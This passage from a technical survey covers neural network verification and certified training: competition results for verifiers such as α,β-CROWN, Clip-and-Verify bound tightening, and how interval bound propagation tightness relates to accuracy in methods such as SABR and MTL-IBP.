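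Image classifiers are harder to verify. One benchmark has two networks, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, that sort photographs into 100 classes. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems, 100 with proofs and 29 with counterexamples. These results are a poor guide to how often a typical image can be verified, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed images that the basic CROWN method could verify.

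Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes existing problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the networks' functions. For example, it can replace a neuron whose value z is positive with t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z), which always equals z. If t lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The true answer to most competition problems is unknown. When tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the property. In 2025, they found that the same input could violate a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding errors. They therefore published two sets of results, one requiring the violation to occur on the evaluation computer and one allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

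Neither count measures unsoundness precisely. The strict rule can reject a real counterexample and so leave a false proof unpenalized. With the tolerance, an input that comes very close to a violation can count against a correct proof. Both counts also include violations that a tool claimed without supplying a valid input.

Most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which doesn't compute sound bounds. It samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if none of them violates it. On a sentence-classifier benchmark of 1,080 problems, it reported 795 properties as true. α,β-CROWN reported 433 as true and found counterexamples to the other 647. Under the strict rule, only 21 of SobolBox's answers there counted as wrong.

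On the photograph benchmark, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties were true and received the highest score under the strict rule. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 properties, and if those counterexamples are valid, at least 19 of NNV's answers must be wrong. With the tolerance, the organizers counted exactly 19 wrong answers for NNV across the regular track. NNV includes several sound methods and a statistical one that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

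A false proof is hard to detect if no tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of problems with built-in counterexamples, some of them hard for standard attacks to find. Every property in it is false, so any claimed proof is an error. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

### Loose intermediate bounds during the search

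Branch and bound eventually removes the looseness of a relaxation, but a looser relaxation needs more splits. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) examines one reason relaxations stay loose in current verifiers. Each split restricts the possible inputs, which could narrow the intervals of neurons throughout the network. But hidden neurons far outnumber the outputs, so updating all their intervals takes a lot of computation. Existing tools therefore usually keep the hidden neurons' original intervals and tighten only the final bound, which leaves the triangles inside the network as large as they were for the full input set.

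For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the intervals by back-substitution can take about 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, processing 10,000 subproblems one after another would take about 28 hours.

Clip-and-Verify uses linear formulas that the verifier has already computed. When the verifier splits on a neuron and assumes that its input is at least zero, the neuron's upper formula must also be at least zero, which gives a linear constraint on the network's inputs. The final bound gives another constraint, because the verifier only needs to consider inputs for which this bound does not already prove the property.

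*Relaxed clipping* uses these constraints to shrink the input box. Suppose x and y each lie in [0, 1], and a split requires x + y ≥ 1.5. Since neither variable can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5. The new box has a quarter of the original area. A neuron with input x − 0.4 previously had the interval [−0.4, 0.6] and was unstable. On the new box, its interval is [0.1, 0.6], so it is always active. The verifier only needs to substitute the new input ranges into its stored formulas, which takes about 0.3 seconds instead of 10 in the example above.

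However, the smaller box does not enforce the constraint x + y ≥ 1.5. It includes the point (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1. A neuron with input x + y − 1.2 therefore gets the interval [−0.2, 0.8] and still appears unstable, although the true minimum of its input is 0.3.

*Complete clipping* keeps the relation by adding it with a multiplier β, which must not be negative. The verifier minimizes

x + y − 1.2 + β(1.5 − x − y)

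over the box. The added term is never positive when the constraint holds, so every β gives a valid lower bound. With β = 1, x and y cancel and the bound is 0.3, which is exact. For a single constraint, the verifier finds the best multiplier by sorting the points at which a coefficient changes sign. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a general linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

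Zhou and colleagues added both methods to α,β-CROWN and report up to 96% fewer subproblems across their benchmarks. A 96% reduction leaves about 1/25 of the subproblems, which corresponds to between four and five fewer levels of splits in a full binary tree.

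## Networks trained to lose little from the assumption

In experiments by Salman and colleagues, the relaxation left a much smaller gap on networks trained with it than on other networks. Certified training aims for this effect by including a verifier's bound in the loss, so that training favours weights for which the bound is tight enough to prove robustness. Most current methods use IBP bounds, although IBP is the loosest of the common relaxations.

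### Putting the bound into the loss

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the correct class scores far above the other classes and grows as the margins shrink. To make a network robust, training should minimize the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause, but computing this worst-case loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a changed image found by an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which can be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

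Gowal and colleagues were not the first to train with interval bounds, but they made the approach work well in 2018. For each training image, they compute worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and every rival at its upper bound. They then minimize

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training, while the perturbation radius ε grows from 0 to its target. The gradual increase in ε was found to be necessary.

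Training with this loss can tighten the bound. Suppose a score is px − qx, where p and q are nonnegative weights on two paths, and x lies within 0.1 of 1. The weights p = 3 and q = 1 compute the same function as p = 2 and q = 0, so the ordinary loss is the same for both pairs. The score's exact minimum is also the same, 1.8, but the IBP lower bound, 0.9p − 1.1q, is 1.6 for the first pair and 1.8 for the second. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore favours the second pair, and tightness rises from 1/2 to 1. In a real network, each weight belongs to many paths, so removing the cancellation between paths usually changes the function.

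Mao and colleagues prove a local version of this effect for deep linear networks. To first order, a small training step that reduces the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss cannot lower tightness. They assume that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that weight changes have a sufficiently larger relative effect on the IBP radius than on the true radius.

### The first comparison with exact answers

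Gowal and colleagues reduced the best verified error, a verifier's upper bound on robust error, from 19.32% to 8.05% on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 8/255. To check how much of this error came from the looseness of IBP, they verified the same trained networks with IBP alone and with an MILP solver.

| Dataset | ε | Verified error with IBP | Verified error with the solver |
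|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

In five of the seven rows, the difference is less than one percentage point. The solver's figures can be slightly too high because an image counts as an error if neither the solver nor a fallback linear program settles it in time. The largest difference, almost six points, is for CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, which is also the only setting where IBP training did worse than the earlier method of Wong and colleagues.

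This training made the networks less accurate on unaltered images. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images, compared with 48.84% for an ordinarily trained one. IBP proved 6.13% of the images robust at ε = 1/255.

### Measuring local tightness

Bounds can be loose even when error rates are similar. If the true minimum of a margin is 10 and IBP gives a lower bound of 1, both values prove the image robust. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness directly. For ReLU networks, they use local tightness, the ratio of the rates at which the optimal box and the IBP box start to widen as the input radius grows from zero.

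To calculate it, they run one image through the network, remove the inactive neurons from the weight matrices and apply the two radius formulas for linear networks.

They compared local tightness with the true tightness, which they computed with MILP for a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST. They trained one version with PGD and one with IBP, both at a radius of 0.05. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained at a radius of 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, but local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained one.

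These errors are far smaller than the differences between training methods. The approximation works because few neurons are unstable, about 1% for the networks and radii common in this literature. However, the MILP check covers only a small network, and most of the later measurements are on larger ones.

### Tightness and accuracy after training

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on CIFAR-10, using the same four-layer convolutional architecture. COLT trains with a tighter relaxation and no IBP bounds. IBP-R adds IBP bounds only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a small part of the input set. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

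| Training | ε | Accuracy | Local tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD (adversarial) | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
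| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At 2/255, a tightness of 0.001 means the IBP box around a typical image grows about 1,000 times as fast as the optimal box. After IBP training, it grows only about 1.25 times as fast, but accuracy is 18 points lower. At both radii, methods with higher tightness have lower accuracy.

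The relation between tightness and certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP training produces the tightest bounds and the lowest certified accuracy in the table. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest bounds also certify the most images. An experiment on a smaller network, with radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, showed a similar pattern. The restrictions that IBP training imposes reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 but increased it at radii of 0.01 and above.

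### Width and depth

At random initialization, tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. However, when Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then dropped. They take this to mean that deeper networks need stronger restrictions on their weights to keep the bounds usable, which cancels the benefit of the additional layers.

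Extra width helped more consistently. As the width of a seven-layer network increased from half to 16 times the standard, tightness decreased gradually, but the certified share of training images kept rising, with diminishing gains. For a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers, widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803 and raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%.

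The gains on standard architectures were smaller. Doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that certified accuracy improved in all settings.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

A tighter relaxation certifies more images on a fixed network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter relaxations are also better for training, using five relaxations. The table shows their results for a convolutional digit classifier at ε = 0.3. They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Their tightness score is the area under the curve of certified images against perturbation radius on an ordinarily trained network, rather than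 the ratio defined earlier. Higher values mean tighter bounds.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN with IBP for inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

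If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies on the same network. The best network for the looser relaxation therefore does at least as well under the tighter one. Symbolic intervals are strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with them gave a worse result. Since the IBP-trained network would do at least as well under symbolic intervals, training with them must have failed to find weights that good.

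Training adjusts weights by following the gradient of the loss, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that can make this gradient misleading. One is discontinuity. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + w), where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a trainable weight. CROWN bounds the neuron from below with a line whose slope is 0 if w is at most 0 and 1 if w is slightly larger. As w rises past 0, CROWN's lower bound therefore drops from 0 to −1, although the true minimum and the IBP bound both stay at 0.

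Symbolic intervals can jump in the other direction. For the difference of two such neurons, the lower bound is −1 − w while both are unstable. It approaches −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to the exact value of 0 when both neurons become stable. Just below w = 1, the slope leads training to reduce w, although a tiny increase would eliminate the error.

The other property is sensitivity. If the first-layer weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, each IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) at unstable neurons is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, and later layers add and multiply many such ratios. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 60,000. The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many local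 optima where training gets stuck.

To test whether discontinuity itself does harm, they loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1 on both sides before each ReLU. Training with these bounds gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. They then tried variants with tighter bounds, which widen the intervals by a smaller amount that jumps as the weights change. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% when there were few jumps, but with about a thousand times as many it fell to an average of 57.0% over four runs, which varied widely.

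In the same experiment, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% to 73.4% as the continuous widening grew from 0.01 to 2, so looseness is not an advantage in itself. IBP does well because its bounds are easy to optimize. The two properties do not fully determine the outcome, and the paradox has exceptions. On one network for images of clothing, CROWN with IBP for the inner layers certified 41.1% of the images, compared with 40.4% for IBP alone.

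### Training on small boxes

SABR keeps IBP's simple calculation but applies it to a smaller box. An attack first looks for a harmful change to the input within the permitted set. SABR then propagates a box around the changed input, whose width is a fraction λ of the full width. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) uses SABR with λ = 0.1 to train networks that encode and reconstruct data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a box one tenth as wide in every direction covers 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the permitted volume.

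An example with a linear margin shows why this can help. Suppose the margin is 2 at the reference image and 1 at the worst permitted change, and tightness is 0.2. IBP overestimates the drop of 1 by a factor of 5 and gives a lower bound of 2 − 5 = −3. With λ = 0.1, the centre of the small box can be nine tenths of the way to the worst point, where the margin is 1.1. The IBP drop within the small box is 0.5, so the result is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, which is much closer to the true minimum of 1.

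In a real network, the attack may miss the worst point and the small box may not contain it. The result can then be above the true minimum, so it is not a sound bound. This is harmless in training, because a branch-and-bound verifier such as α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB later checks the trained network on the full input set with sound bounds.

Other methods mix attacks and IBP differently. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest. MTL-IBP minimizes α times the IBP loss plus 1 − α times the loss from the attack.

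Mao and colleagues varied λ to see how much tightness was useful. SABR is the same as IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 lowered tightness sharply and improved ordinary and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Tightness depended mainly on λε, the radius of the box used in training, and much less on ε.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

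*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR and reported that it beat all earlier methods in every setting, on both ordinary and certified accuracy. Such comparisons usually use one configuration per method, though each method can be tuned in many ways to trade one kind of accuracy for the other. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* instead compares each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which one kind of accuracy cannot be raised without lowering the other.

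An automated search of 300 trials per benchmark tuned each method. All the networks used a standard seven-layer convolutional architecture, and α,β-CROWN verified the selected ones with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and 300 seconds for MNIST. The paper lists two configurations for each method and benchmark, chosen for comparison with earlier results. The table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy first. Here CROWN-IBP is a training method that can shift from CROWN to IBP bounds during training, unlike the fixed relaxation in the previous table.

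| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00% | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25% | 76.33 / 60.94% | 52.47 / 34.41% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55% | 80.15 / 64.44% | 54.93 / 34.96% | 40.61 / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73% | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |

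At small radii, the newer methods keep their advantage after tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP exceed IBP by over 8 points in certified accuracy and about 11 points in ordinary accuracy. SABR generally has the higher ordinary accuracy of the two, and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy.

At larger radii, the ranking largely disappears. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front, and their certified accuracies in the table are within one point of each other. The paper treats differences of up to half a point as insignificant because repeated training runs can vary by that much. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.04% of the images at this radius in 2018, so certified accuracy has risen by only about three points in eight years.

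Some earlier differences between methods came from poor tuning. CTBench, a benchmark published in 2025 by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, had tuned methods systematically, but for a single trade-off that often favoured certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it reported 20.96% certified accuracy for SABR and 27.73% for MTL-IBP. The 2026 search raised these to 28.86% and 30.67%, which reduced the difference from almost 7 points to less than 2. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search gave better results when training put more weight on the ordinary loss, a step that Gowal and colleagues had taken with κ but later work had dropped.

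All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the search used the test images to choose the settings, a common practice in this field. When the paper repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

### Tightness and robustness

High tightness makes a robust network easy to certify, but it does not make a network robust. A network that computes 100x along a single path has a tightness of 1, so a change of 0.01 in x still moves its output by 1. A robust network does not need high tightness either. At 2/255, the IBP-R network has a tightness of 0.033, so its IBP box grows about 30 times as fast as the optimal box, but a stronger verifier proved it robust on 62.0% of the images. The IBP-trained network reached only 51.3%.

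Results with different verifiers support this. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained SABR with its original settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 46.29% of the test images for the retrained network, while attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 64.06%. A complete verifier had certified 62.84% for the original SABR network. The two networks come from separate training runs, but the difference of more than 16 points suggests that many images are robust even though CROWN's bounds are too loose to prove it. At 8/255, CROWN certified 34.47% and the complete verifier 35.13%, so the complete verifier added very little.

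The evidence that tightness reduces accuracy is less direct, because the methods Mao and colleagues compared also differ in other ways. Their experiment with λ is better controlled, since it changes only the size of the training box, and ordinary accuracy rose as tightness fell. A possible explanation is that the sign conditions for exact IBP bounds limit which functions a network can compute.

High tightness may still be useful at larger radii. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R are more accurate than SABR and IBP, but their certified accuracy is about 3 to 4 points lower. Certified accuracy alone doesn't show whether their networks are less robust at this radius or the verifier is failing to prove robustness that exists.
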